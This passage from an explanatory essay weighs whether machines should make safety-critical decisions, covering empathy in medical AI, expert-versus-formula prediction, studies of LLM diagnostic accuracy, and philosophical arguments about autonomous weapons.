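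Montemayor and colleagues accept that AI may become good at cognitive empathy, which is recognising what someone feels. *Considering the Role of Human Empathy in AI-Driven Therapy* (2024) also expects AI to do this well, although it does not share people's joy or sorrow. Montemayor and colleagues find it alarming that AI could recognise feelings without sharing them, because psychopathic patients also read other people's feelings well but feel no remorse. However, they apply their argument only to patient care, and see enormous potential for AI in diagnostics. This exemption is hard to reconcile with their first point, that a correct diagnosis often depends on a history that patients give only to an empathic listener.

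Parts of the argument are open to doubt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some philosophers reject the idea that empathy is resonance. The claim about accidents would also apply to a gas detector, which has no intention to help, yet it is no accident that it detects gas. *Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings* (2026) states that health care usually defines empathy as understanding a patient's feelings and communicating that understanding. Requiring a machine to feel as well would hold it to a stricter standard than this definition sets for clinicians.

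The evidence about disclosure is also limited because it concerns what patients *perceive*. If a patient talks because she senses that someone is worried about her, a machine that gave the same impression might learn as much. Montemayor and colleagues would call this manipulation. That is a serious charge about honesty, but it does not show that the machine would get a worse history. A machine also does not always need to seem worried. *Cautious optimism*, a 2025 study of public views on medical AI, describes one participant who did not want to tell a human doctor certain things for fear of being judged. Another found some subjects hard to speak about because of past trauma, which the study took as a sign that some experiences may be difficult to relay to a machine. The woman with the heart attack might confide in a questionnaire because it cannot look shocked, or she might hold back because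 she worries about who will read her answers.

The case for felt empathy is stronger where being cared for is part of the treatment. *What Is Required for Empathic AI?* (2024) gives the examples of mental health therapy and the long-term treatment of chronic illness, where feeling cared for is associated with better health. Even there, AI should be compared with the clinicians patients actually meet. *Exploring the Ethical Challenges of Conversational AI in Mental Health Care* (2025) reports researchers' concern that AI would miss a hard-to-define "x-factor" that professionals detect in patients, though the same researchers conceded that not all professionals are good at detecting it.

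### A model that receives the person's own account

In 2022, Cen and Raghavan wrote that most, if not all, data-driven rules had fixed inputs. If a judge learned late in a case that a defendant had children to support, the judge could take this into account, but it could not change a risk score that had no input for children. Language models have largely removed this limit. The woman in the hospital could type three sentences about her son, and a chatbot would use them in its reply.

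Kidder and colleagues tried something similar with GPT-4. They described a case in which an employer rejected a job applicant because of a gap in employment, and the applicant explained that the gap came from caring for a dying parent. When they asked the model what it would do, it leaned towards reconsidering the applicant. Kidder and colleagues concede that a sufficiently capable model could honour the right to be an exception, if that right only means having the details of one's appeal count in the decision.

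They think it means more, and they use a deliberately silly example to explain why: a loan officer who approves or rejects applicants at random. He may happen to approve a woman whose unusual circumstances justify a loan, but he has not honoured her right to be an exception, because her circumstances played no part in his choice. Cen and Raghavan use a coin flip to make a related point about sentencing, that a random rule is unfit for a decision that could do great harm, even when it turns out to be right.

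Both examples show that a correct result is not enough, but not that empathy is necessary. The random loan officer's decision has no connection to the applicant's circumstances, whereas a model's decision does if it changes in response to her explanation. Kidder and colleagues accept that language models are far from random. They still object that a model is confined to correlation, because it learned from other people's cases and can assess a person only "on paper", whereas a human judge can be present and attend to the person's current state of mind.

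This argument confuses how a system learned with what it uses when it decides. The doctor also learned about fear and family from other people, mostly long before he met this patient. If correlation just means looking up similar cases, it soon fails, because no earlier patient wrote those three sentences. A model that responds sensibly to them has to generalise. It may rely on crude resemblance, or it may have learned something like the psychological laws of the theory-based method, since human writing is full of them.

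Experiments can help to show whether a language model relies only on correlation. Kidder and colleagues cite work by Michal Kosinski in which models, most recently GPT-4, matched seven-year-old children at predicting what someone with a false belief will do. They also cite Tomer Ullman, who made small changes to such tests in 2023. A model correctly predicted that a person would be misled by the wrong label on an opaque container, but it made the same prediction when the container was transparent and when the person could not read. The model seems to have relied on the changed tests' resemblance to the original. But Ullman's results describe the models of 2023, and they cannot show that correlation is the only method a language model could ever have.

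The job applicant was also an easy case, since few people would hold a dying parent against anyone. A harder test would change the one fact the excuse depends on. If the woman adds that a paid carer is with her son until Monday, her explanation no longer accounts for her refusal, and a good judge would look for another reason. A model that kept sympathising about the son would have recognised that the story was sad without understanding how it related to her refusal. A model that passed would still lack affective matching, so it would not have empathy in Coplan's sense.

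### Decisions with no time to listen

Kidder and colleagues start from the plea "Try to see things from my point of view!" When a pedestrian steps in front of a car, there is no time for her to make this plea or for the driver to consider it. The driver needs to know where she will be in a second and how hard he can brake, and he is not judging her character. The crude theory of mind that Goodall asks of automated cars would help with this, but sharing her terror would not.

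Drivers have a little more time for empathy in slower moments on the road. A driver may see an old man hesitating at a crossing, imagine that the man cannot tell whether the car will wait, and stop early to reassure him. A rule that gives hesitant pedestrians more time would achieve much the same, but someone must first see the need for it. Empathy may therefore do more good in the engineers who write such rules, because they have months to imagine crossing a road as a blind man or a small child.

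The right to be an exception does apply to driving, however. Cen and Raghavan mention a car that classifies a person as part of the road and fails to stop. A man crawling after a fall, for example, has an unusual outline, which makes him an exception to the car's rule through no fault of his own. He has a right to a car that detects its own uncertainty and slows down, and it can do this without a conversation or any feeling.

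### When respect costs lives

Kidder and colleagues see no reason in principle why a well-trained model could not match and eventually surpass people at attributing mental states and judging character. Their case for human judges therefore rests partly on respect. They argue that making the effort to understand someone is a way of honouring her, and that accuracy cannot replace this effort. They leave open whether the effort is valuable in itself or only for what it achieves.

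Suppose that doctors who listen with great empathy decide which patients with chest pain may go home, and that 5 in every 1,000 patients die because of a wrong decision. With a model that cannot empathise, 2 in every 1,000 would die this way. Keeping the doctors in charge then means three more deaths per thousand patients, which is hard to see as a way of respecting the people who die. An individual patient might reasonably accept an extra risk of 0.3% to have a person listen to her, as people accept small risks for other things they value. A hospital that imposed the risk on everyone would need a better justification.

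Woodson's case was different because no later event could have shown that death was the correct sentence. The decision was about what he deserved, which depended partly on the threats against him. The woman's refusal is partly similar, since what counts as a good outcome for her depends on what she cares about. When chest-pain patients go home, by contrast, it soon becomes clear who should have stayed. The case for requiring empathy is much stronger when a person's own reasons help determine the right decision than when the decision is a prediction that anyone can check.

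Members of the public seem to make a similar distinction. For *A cold, technical decision-maker*, Woodruff, Asare Anderson and colleagues (2020) held workshops with 60 people in four countries, who mostly saw AI as good at mechanical tasks but incapable of morally complex judgement. They wanted what the researchers call negotiability, the chance to get past the formal criteria. But Woodruff and colleagues also cite British citizens' juries that ranked accuracy above explanations in health care, but not in the other situations they considered. This is only indirect evidence, because people can want an explanation without wanting empathy. Patients interviewed for *Ethical use of artificial intelligence to prevent sudden cardiac death* thought AI was objective about data, but believed that only a doctor could properly assess a patient's specific situation and values.

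A hospital might try to have both by letting the model decide who goes home and giving every patient a nurse who listens to objections. *Why care resists coding* (2026), which defends the moral limits of medical AI, objects mainly to systems that replace part of the human contact with patients, and less to those that support a clinician who remains answerable. But patients will soon learn that talking to the nurse is pointless if she cannot change the decision. Letting her change it may mean that some of the three lives are lost again through her mistakes, although she may also save a patient whose reason for objecting was never in the record.

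## The view that decision-makers should be judged by their results

If you judge decision-makers by their results, whether the nurse should have the power to change the model's decisions depends on whether her changes save more patients than they lose. How well she or the model understands the patients matters only to the extent that it affects how many are saved or lost.

James Moor defended this position in his 1979 reply to Weizenbaum. He defined competence as the ability to perform at a given level, so he thought people should assess a computer much as they assess a surgeon, by gathering evidence. He thought nobody knew whether computers would ever match people at most kinds of decision, and he did not claim that the evidence of his day favoured them. He criticised both Dreyfus's pessimism and the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who had announced in 1958 that machines could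 already think.

Weizenbaum had objected to the "bases" of a computer's decisions. Moor complained that "bases" could mean either the computer's internal workings or the reasons it can give. He thought it seldom helped to ask whether the workings were like a person's. A draughts program of the time looked a few moves ahead, as people do, but then scored each position with a polynomial. Whether it decided on the same basis as a person therefore depended on how one described it. Moor required only that the workings reliably produce good decisions.

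The importance of reasons depends on the kind of decision. Under what Moor calls *clear standards*, every decision turns out right or wrong. A bettor who regularly picks winning horses need not explain his picks, and a good explanation does not make up for losing ones. Under *fuzzy standards*, it is hard to say which decisions were right. Nobody can count how many of a professor's grades were correct, so anyone who doubts a grade has to look at the professor's reasons for it. Moor's example of a machine working under fuzzy standards was MYCIN, a program with more than 200 rules for recommending antibiotics. It could show a doctor how it had reached its advice, and in an early evaluation experts accepted 75% of its recommendations. The standards for the sentence in Woodson's case were extremely fuzzy, so on Moor's account the reasons for it would matter more than any decision-maker's track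 record.

Moor also rejects three rules for restricting computers. The first would keep computers away from any decision that people want to make. But if a computer's diagnoses saved many more lives, the doctors' wish to go on diagnosing would hardly outweigh that. The second would keep computers away from decisions that people make better, but some work is so dangerous or tedious that slightly worse decisions from a computer might be preferable. The third would let people override every decision. Moor imagines computers that drive cars with far fewer deaths, except that the accident rate rises sharply when people take over. He thinks there would then be a persuasive case for not letting people take over.

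The only decisions he would never leave to computers are those about our basic goals and values, such as promoting human life and reducing suffering, and how to rank them. We judge every other decision by these goals, so if a computer chose them, we would have nothing left to check its choice against.

### Experts against formulas

When Moor wrote, psychologists had already spent twenty-five years collecting the kind of evidence he wanted. Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, began this work in 1954 with a short book that compared two ways of making predictions from information about a person. In clinical prediction, an expert thinks the case over, perhaps with colleagues. In statistical prediction, a fixed formula or table combines the facts, so the same facts always give the same answer. Aegisdottir (2006) gives the example of suicide risk. A psychologist uses the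 clinical method by forming an impression that a client may be suicidal, and the statistical method by entering the client's details into a formula that also accounts for how common suicide is.

Meehl found about twenty studies that compared the two methods, and in nearly all of them the formula predicted at least as well as the experts. Many clinicians objected that statistics describe groups, while they treat individuals. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, reply by imagining a patient who asks how many people die during an operation her doctor recommends. She would not be reassured if he said she was unique and should not want to be a mere statistic. This also answers part of the case for a right to be an exception. The death rate among similar patients is often the best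 information anyone has about her risk, and ignoring it does not treat her as an individual. Cen and Raghavan could agree, since they ask only that someone look for relevant differences before relying on the rate.

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), the best-known summary of this research, is a meta-analysis of 136 studies of human health and behaviour in which experts and formulas made predictions about the same cases. The philosophers Bishop and Trout, in *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment*, stress that the experts always had at least as much information as the formulas, and often more. On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate. They were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, while experts were substantially better in 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two were about equally accurate.

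Formulas often tie with experts and rarely lose to them. A tie may be enough for an institution that wants to save money, but it gives a patient no safety reason to prefer the formula. Meehl's summary was slightly more favourable to formulas. In a 1996 preface that Pollock quotes in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl wrote that no more than 5% of studies favoured clinicians. Aegisdottir's later meta-analysis of 67 mental-health studies also favoured formulas, which were 13% more accurate in its strictest comparison.

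Grove and colleagues also found that experts did relatively worse when their information included an interview. This is a problem for the view that empathy improves judgements about people, because a good listener should have an advantage in an interview. Listening can still be useful, since people seem to be good at gathering information but poor at combining it, and a formula can use an interviewer's ratings as inputs. The doctor who learned about the heart patient's son had a fact that no formula had, but he might still have done worse than a formula at combining it with twenty others to estimate her chance of dying at home.

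### Why formulas do well

In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein blame much of the experts' disadvantage on noise, which is variation among judgements that should be the same. At one insurance company they describe, executives expected two underwriters pricing the same risk to differ by about 10%, but the typical difference was 55%. One person's judgements also vary. Doctors, for instance, are more likely to prescribe opioids near the end of a long day. A formula gives the same answer to the same facts at any time of day.

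This consistency can make up for a good deal of crudeness, because noise adds to error in the same way as bias does:

average squared error = bias² + noise²

Suppose doctors' estimates of a patient's risk of dying are right on average but vary with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, while a crude formula always puts the risk 3 points too high. The doctors' average squared error is 25, and the formula's is 9.

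Formulas also weigh facts better than experts do. An expert may give too much weight to a vivid detail, and a different weight to the same detail next week. A formula fitted to past outcomes gives each fact the weight that would have predicted those outcomes best. Even a formula fitted to the experts' own judgements can beat them. *Noise* describes a study in which the psychologist Lewis Goldberg built a simple formula for each of a group of clinicians, using only the weights that the clinician seemed to give to each test score. The formula usually diagnosed patients better than the clinician it imitated. This suggests that the clinicians added little useful insight into individual patients beyond those weights, although they had seen only test scores and so had little else to go on.

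Consistency is a drawback when the formula is wrong, because every hospital that uses it will make the same mistake. Doctors who make different mistakes can sometimes catch one another's.

### The broken-leg case

Meehl himself described a case in which an expert should ignore a formula. The formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but then his doctor reports that he has just broken his leg. Broken legs are too rare to be included in the formula, yet anyone can see that he will probably stay at home.

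Always giving a person the last word can make predictions less accurate. Suppose the formula makes 1,000 such predictions and gets 900 right. Something like a broken leg explains 10 of the 100 errors. An observer notices 8 of these 10 cases, but she also mistakenly sees a broken leg in 30 others, perhaps because the professor was limping slightly. The formula is right in about nine out of ten of those, say 27. If she reverses all 38 predictions, she corrects 11 errors and introduces 27 new ones, so the number of correct predictions falls from 900 to 884.

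She does better if she waits to see the plaster cast before reversing a prediction. She may then notice only 6 of the real cases, but if she wrongly reverses only 2 predictions, the number of correct predictions rises to 904.

A person who reverses some of a formula's predictions improves its results only if the formula was wrong in more than half of the cases she reverses. If the formula is right 90% of the time, it makes nine correct predictions for every error, so whatever prompts her to step in must be more than nine times as common among the errors as among the correct predictions. If the formula is right 99% of the time, it must be more than 99 times as common. Someone who improves a mediocre formula may therefore make a good one less accurate, even if she is equally perceptive in both cases.

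The calculation changes when one mistake is much worse than the other, as it usually is in safety-critical decisions. Suppose that sending home a patient with a heart attack does 99 times as much harm as keeping a healthy patient overnight. A nurse who overrules a model to keep patients in does more good than harm if she is right more than 1% of the time, but if she overrules it to send patients home, she has to be right more than 99% of the time. The hospital in the last section could therefore let its nurse keep patients in freely, provided it had enough beds, and require strong evidence before she sent home anyone the model would keep. A later section looks at how selective people are in practice, using judges who override algorithms.

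### Systems that can read about the broken leg

Meehl's formula had no input for a broken leg, but a language model can respond to the words "leg in plaster to the hip" in a patient's notes. On the results view, it does not matter that the model has never been in pain. Moor similarly argued that a computer might treat infections very competently without ever having one.

McCoy and colleagues (2025) tested something close to the broken-leg skill, using 750 questions described in PC Med Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* Each question presents a patient and then adds a fact, and the model has to say how that fact changes the likelihood of a diagnosis or the case for a treatment. The models did about as well as medical students but worse than senior residents and attending physicians (fully qualified hospital doctors), and they tended to be overconfident. The test scores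 answers against those of expert panels, so a model would lose marks if it was right and the panel was wrong. Even so, the results suggest that a model can read a relevant fact without giving it the right weight, though newer models may do better.

*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI's o1 model with two attending physicians on 76 randomly selected cases of real patients from a Boston hospital's emergency department, and the model did better. The model and the physicians read the same health records as they stood at three moments, and listed the likely diagnoses each time. Two other physicians graded the lists without knowing which were the model's. When guessing the source, one answered "can't tell" 84% of the time and the other 94%. The table gives the share of cases in which each list included the correct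 diagnosis or one very close to it.

| | Arrival (triage) | Seen by emergency doctor | Admission to ward or intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 67.1% | 72.4% | 81.6% |
| Physician 1 | 55.3% | 61.8% | 78.9% |
| Physician 2 | 50.0% | 52.6% | 69.7% |

At triage, the model found the diagnosis for 51 patients and the two physicians found it for 42 and 38. This put the physicians 12 and 17 percentage points behind the model when the record contains least and their grasp of the situation might be expected to help them most. The differences were statistically significant at the first two moments but not at admission.

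However, the physicians also had to work from text. They could not see how ill a patient looked or hear the distress in her voice, and Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that doctors routinely use such signs. The experiment therefore removed much of the context that people are supposed to be good at using. It shows that the model reasoned better from a written record, but not that it would have done better at the bedside.

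The task was also narrower than emergency medicine. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of machine learning, objects that giving a second opinion on a diagnosis is not the same as making decisions in real time or managing a patient. Brodeur and colleagues call this part of their work a proof of concept, because emergency doctors often have to decide whom to treat first and whom to admit before they know the diagnosis. The graders gave the same score only 54% of the time, and two physicians are a small sample of the profession.

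In a separate set of training cases, Brodeur and colleagues measured how many "cannot-miss" diagnoses, the dangerous ones that a doctor must consider, appeared on each list. The model included a median of 92% of them, which was not significantly better than the physicians' result. This comparison may matter more for safety than the others. Another 2026 study, by Rao and colleagues, found that language models settled on a diagnosis too early when the information was still uncertain, according to M3 Global Research.

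*The New England Journal of Medicine* regularly publishes difficult cases with a discussion by an invited expert. In *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (2025), five physicians compared these discussions with ones written by an AI system called CaBot. They identified the source correctly in 16 of 62 trials. One physician found "human speech patterns" in CaBot's text and "AI speech patterns" in the expert's. The physicians also rated CaBot's text higher for the quality of its diagnoses and how well it justified them. Moor would have welcomed evidence about justifications, but the physicians were rating how good the reasons seemed, and a fluent writer can make a wrong diagnosis seem reasonable. The cases are also tidier than most hospital records, which, as Brodeur and colleagues warn, may make a model look more capable than it is.

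### What a good record can hide

Small trials reveal little about rare failures. If a model makes a fatal mistake with one patient in a hundred, a trial of 76 patients has a 47% chance (0.99⁷⁶) of including no such patient. A larger trial is more likely to include some, but a good average can still hide their deaths. Robotaxi crash rates, which a later section examines, are averages of the same kind.

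Comparing only overall averages can also lead people to miss a better option. Suppose that among 900 ordinary patients, doctors make 27 serious errors and a model makes 9. Among 100 unusual patients, doctors make 5 and the model makes 15. The model is safer overall, with 24 errors against 32. But if the model decided the ordinary cases and doctors decided the unusual ones, there would be only 14. Someone who cares only about results should prefer this arrangement. However, a person or a machine would have to recognise which patients are unusual before anything goes wrong, which is the broken-leg problem again.

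The choice of measure can be just as misleading. The most quoted figures from the study by Brodeur and colleagues come from five cases about managing a patient's care, in which the model had a median score of 89% and physicians with conventional resources had 34%. allenlimd, in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, points out that the marking scheme adds up points for 22 items and deducts none for excessive or wrong tests. An answer that lists nearly everything therefore scores well, while a physician who names only the three things she would do cannot. The extra tests could subject a patient to delay, radiation or a lumbar puncture.

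Plain accuracy has a similar fault because it treats all errors alike. Scantamburlo, Charlesworth and Cristianini (2018), in *Machine Decisions and Human Consequences*, explain that many systems first compute a score and then compare it with a cut-off. Moving the cut-off produces fewer misses and more false alarms, or the reverse. Suppose that 20 out of 1,000 patients with chest pain are having a heart attack:

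| | Heart attacks missed | Patients kept in needlessly | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low cut-off | 2 | 98 | 90% |
| High cut-off | 10 | 40 | 95% |

The more accurate setting sends home eight more people with heart attacks.

Someone has to choose the cut-off, and the choice depends on how bad a missed heart attack is compared with an unnecessary night in hospital. This complicates Moor's proposal that people choose the values and let computers do the rest. Johnson (2025), in *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'*, argues that values are too intertwined with computers' decisions to be separated from them. Her objection seems too strong for the chest-pain model, since a hospital could discuss the cut-off openly and write it down. It applies better to a chatbot that tells people whether to go to hospital. The chatbot's caution comes from its training as a whole, and there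 may be no single number that anyone chose or could change.

Some things people want from a decision-maker are hard to count as results. Scantamburlo and colleagues discuss a British tool that predicts whether offenders will commit further crimes. They treat accuracy as one of four standards for it, alongside fairness, transparency and accountability, and privacy and free expression. A defender of the results view can count unequal error rates as results, but a suspect's ability to challenge a prediction is harder to count unless challenges improve the predictions. The defender has to say either that this ability is valuable only for its effects or that results are not all that matters.

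Even a complete and well-chosen record of results covers only past cases. Scantamburlo and colleagues state the usual guarantee that error rates will probably stay close to those in the test if new cases come from the same distribution. Their example is a pregnancy test that is tested on teenagers and then sold to middle-aged women, for whom it may work less well. A hospital that tests a model in winter and uses it in a heatwave takes a similar risk.

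Brodeur and colleagues checked whether the model they tested, o1-preview, might have seen published cases during its training. On 143 journal cases, its suggestions included the correct diagnosis in 79.8% of those published before its training data ended and 73.5% of those published later. That difference could easily be due to chance, so memory probably does not explain most of the model's success. But newer models had replaced o1-preview before the study appeared in print. A surgeon with a good record will be much the same next month, whereas a hospital that buys a model because of a published trial may get a different model from the one tested.

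Moor saw part of this difficulty, warning that a program with hidden bugs can perform well in general. He thought it could be very useful in practice to examine a computer's internal workings as well as its record. He also held people responsible for continuing to ask what a computer is competent to do and what evidence shows it. For a safety-critical decision, that means monitoring the system after it comes into use, when a patient's death may be the first evidence of a new kind of failure.

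## The view that machines should not make some decisions however well they perform

Some critics would keep certain decisions from a machine, especially the decision to kill someone in war, even if years of monitoring showed that it made fewer fatal errors than the people it replaced. On the results view, such a machine should go on deciding. The critics may well expect machines to make terrible mistakes, but their objection does not depend on that.

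Their main example is the autonomous weapon. A News, a Turkish broadcaster, explains that a person activates such a weapon, which then selects and attacks targets without anyone approving the strike. It relies on its sensors and a stored description of its targets, so the person who launched it may not know what it will hit, or when or where. A drone whose pilot chooses each target from a distance is not autonomous in this sense.

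Objections to autonomous weapons in principle are easy to confuse with doubts about their abilities. In *Losing Humanity* (2012), Human Rights Watch imagined a frightened mother running after two children who are playing with toy guns near a soldier. The soldier might recognise her fear and the children's game, while a machine might detect only two armed people and a third running towards it. IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* reports a similar warning from Georgia Haines, a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross, that these systems do not understand context as people do and may misidentify targets. Both are doubts about ability, which a better machine could remove. Asking someone whether she would allow a weapon that never mistakes a toy for a gun can show whether she holds the stronger view that machines should not make such decisions however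 well they perform.

Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, raised both kinds of objection in a statement on 13 November 2026. According to Common Dreams, he said that machines cannot understand the value of human life, assess context as humans can or make the complex judgements that international law requires. He added that nobody can hold an object accountable. His points about context and legal judgement concern ability, though he may think the inability is permanent, while those about the value of life and accountability would apply even to a weapon that never hit the wrong person.

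*UN rights chief urges binding treaty on autonomous weapons before too late* (News, 2026) reports that Türk asked for two bans. The first would cover weapons that people cannot fully understand, predict, explain or control, so better engineering might take some weapons outside it. The second would cover every autonomous weapon designed or used to target people, with no exemption for accurate ones. On targeting people, at least, he therefore holds that machines should not make the decision however well they perform.

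### Dignity

Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who was then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, presented the argument from dignity to the UN Human Rights Council in 2013. The argument usually starts from the claim that a machine cannot understand what a life is. The machine matches a man to a pattern and fires, and he has no chance to appeal to anyone's humanity. On this view, killing him this way is wrong even if the machine has correctly identified him as an enemy soldier.

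An artillery shell does not grasp what a life is either, and the gunner may be twenty kilometres away and know almost nothing about the people it will kill. If their deaths are compatible with dignity, a defender of the argument has to explain why autonomy makes a difference. One answer is that the gunner at least chose a place and a moment, and so had to think about who might be there. An autonomous weapon might circle for hours and attack people who were nowhere near when someone launched it. This difference is real, but it depends on how long and how widely the weapon may search. A weapon limited to searching one field for two minutes would be much like the shell.

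Some of the restrictions that humanitarian organisations want would narrow this difference. Daily Times' *UN, Red Cross call for restrictions on 'killer robots'* reports that in 2023 the UN secretary-general and the president of the ICRC jointly called for limits on where, when and for how long autonomous weapons operate. But they also said that machines targeting people would cross a moral line, and no limit on time or area would make that acceptable.

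Defenders of this argument must answer to the people it might harm, as must those who demand empathy with chest-pain patients. If machines attacking a village would kill fewer civilians than soldiers would, the villagers would presumably choose the machines. But unlike a hospital, which tries to save every patient, an army means to kill the enemy soldiers in the village, and a more accurate weapon makes their deaths more likely. The appeal to results is therefore strongest on behalf of civilians, while the enemy soldiers have more to gain from the appeal to dignity.

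Even the soldiers' claim goes beyond their legal rights. A court has to consider what a defendant did, but the law of war generally allows attacks on enemy soldiers because of their status, so a frightened conscript is as lawful a target as an eager volunteer. A right to be an exception would give him little protection in battle, whether a human or a machine was shooting. Anyone who thinks the machine wrongs him has to explain why his killer owes him more consideration than the law requires.

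### Acting for the right reasons

In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) first argue that no machine can reproduce moral judgement because nobody can reduce it to a list of rules. This resembles Dreyfus's argument about background knowledge, and it faces the same difficulty with machines that learn. Their second argument is that even if a machine's choices were as good as the best person's, or better, it would not make them for the right reasons.

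Purves and colleagues illustrate this with a racist who longs to kill people of a certain ethnicity. His country goes to war in self-defence against an invader whose people mostly belong to that group, so he joins the army. He kills many enemy soldiers but always obeys the laws of war. Most people still feel that something is wrong with his conduct, and the just war tradition can explain why, because it requires a right intention. Purves and colleagues think a machine also fails to act for the right reasons, though it feels no hatred. Acting for a reason requires beliefs and desires, or at least the ability to see a fact as counting in favour of an action, and in their view a machine has neither.

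They conclude that the machine's decisions are morally deficient in at least one respect, which leaves open how much the deficiency matters. Civilians would be safer with the law-abiding racist than with a well-meaning soldier who often hit the wrong house. Armies also know little about their soldiers' motives. Many soldiers fire because they are afraid or because their friends are beside them, and their commanders mostly check what they did.

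An officer may have good reasons for launching a weapon that chooses its own targets, but those reasons may not extend to each particular death. She wanted to stop the enemy's advance, and no one had a reason to kill one man rather than the man next to him. A cruise missile does not raise this problem, because a person chose its target. Nor does a platoon given the same order, because a soldier with reasons of his own chooses whom to kill. This is the most persuasive part of the argument, although it identifies something missing from the killing and does not show that supplying it is worth additional deaths.

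If machines cannot act for reasons, a driverless car that brakes for a child does so for no reason of its own, yet the child's parents are unlikely to object. A defender of the argument can reply that people care much more about why someone kills than about why someone refrains from killing. The argument would then apply to weapons but not to most driving.

### The responsibility gap

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that a war can be just only if someone is responsible for the deaths in it. He imagines a highly autonomous weapon that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have signalled that they want to surrender. If a human pilot had done this, we would try him for a war crime.

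Sparrow considers blaming the programmers, the commander or the machine. The programmers may have warned that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, and the more it learns and chooses for itself, the less its choices are theirs. He compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their grown children do. The commander ordered the weapon into action but did not choose the target and could not have predicted it. The machine did choose the target, but it cannot suffer, so nobody can punish it. If it is unfair to blame the people and pointless to blame the machine, there is a responsibility gap, and Sparrow concludes that it is wrong to use the weapon.

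The argument that nobody can fairly be blamed for a machine's wrongful attack is weakest when applied to the commander. Suppose careful trials show one wrongful attack in every 1,000 launches, and she launches the weapon 200 times. The chance of at least one wrongful attack is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%. She could not know which launch would go wrong, but she knew the risk she was taking with other people's lives, and a court could ask whether the military advantage justified it. If she volunteered for the command on those terms, she has little reason to complain that the blame is unfair.

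Better performance, properly measured, would therefore weaken Sparrow's argument. A gap in responsibility would remain where the trials did not resemble the war, because the commander would have no reliable performance figure to answer for. People also escape blame for many unlawful killings by human soldiers, so Sparrow's defenders need to show that machines would make this worse. The other two arguments apply equally to a weapon that never errs.

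Governments have accepted part of his premise. *Машинальный ответ*, an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, reports that in 2019 they agreed that humans must keep responsibility for decisions to use weapons because they cannot transfer it to a machine. This principle rules out blaming the machine but does not establish which person should answer for a death that nobody chose.

### Mercy and its opposite

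While fighting in the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell had an enemy soldier in his sights who was running along the top of a trench, half dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell did not fire. He explains in *Looking Back on the Spanish War* that he had come to shoot fascists, but a man holding up his trousers was "visibly a fellow-creature". The philosopher Michael Walzer discusses this and similar stories in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) because the men in them were lawful targets. A soldier may shoot an enemy who is bathing or half dressed, unless the enemy has surrendered or is too badly wounded to fight.

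Human Rights Watch has cited this kind of restraint in its arguments since 2012. A machine that applied the law perfectly would have killed the man with the trousers, because the law did not protect him. Compassion can lead soldiers to spare people the law permits them to kill. It can also lead them to refuse orders, and Human Rights Watch fears that a dictator whose troops would not fire on a crowd could send machines instead.

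Programmers could add a rule against shooting anyone who is half dressed. The weapon might then spare more men than Orwell did, since he admitted that he was a poor shot, was thinking mainly of getting back to his own trench, and held his fire only partly because of the trousers. But the enemy would soon learn the rule and start sending messengers out half dressed. Mercy is difficult to exploit in this way because nobody can count on it, but that also means a man's life depends on who happens to see him.

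In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), the roboticist Ronald Arkin replies that the feelings that sometimes hold soldiers back also drive them to commit war crimes. He cites a 2006 survey of American soldiers and Marines in Iraq, in which fewer than half agreed that they should treat civilians with dignity and respect. About one in ten admitted mistreating civilians, for example by hitting them unnecessarily, and those with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to have done so. Arkin argues that a robot would not want revenge for a dead friend. It would also not need to protect itself, so it could hold its fire until someone shot at it.

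Arkin designed an "ethical governor", software that checks each proposed attack against the laws of war and the rules of engagement and blocks any that they do not permit. He claims only that robots could eventually behave better than soldiers, not perfectly, and he has supported a moratorium on their use until they can.

The My Lai massacre supports both sides. In March 1968, American soldiers killed several hundred Vietnamese villagers, after weeks in which mines and booby traps had killed and maimed men from their company. Hugh Thompson, an American helicopter pilot, saw the killings, landed between the soldiers and some fleeing villagers, and had the villagers flown out. A working governor would have blocked the killings. But the officers in charge wanted the village destroyed, and people like them might switch off a governor, which they could not do to Thompson.

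Whether machines would kill fewer people than soldiers depends on how often soldiers kill unlawfully and how often they spare lawful targets, and nobody has those figures. Suppose that in 1,000 encounters, soldiers kill 30 people unlawfully and spare 20 lawful targets out of mercy, while machines kill 10 people unlawfully and spare no lawful targets. The machines kill 20 fewer people unlawfully, but they also kill the 20 whom soldiers would have spared, so the totals are equal. If soldiers spare only 5, the machines kill 15 fewer people overall. Armies investigate some unlawful killings, but hardly anyone records when soldiers choose not to fire.

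Arkin's side therefore has to show that machines can tell lawful from unlawful targets in a real war against enemies who try to deceive them, and that the machines would stay restrained even under commanders who did not want restraint. Those who appeal to mercy have to show that it is common enough to matter, or that it is valuable beyond the lives it saves. If they claim only that compassion saves lives, they are also judging by results, just with a different estimate, and better machines could overcome their objection. To hold that machines must not kill however well they perform, they have to argue that a war without any possibility of mercy would be worse even if fewer people died in it.

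### What governments agreed in November 2026

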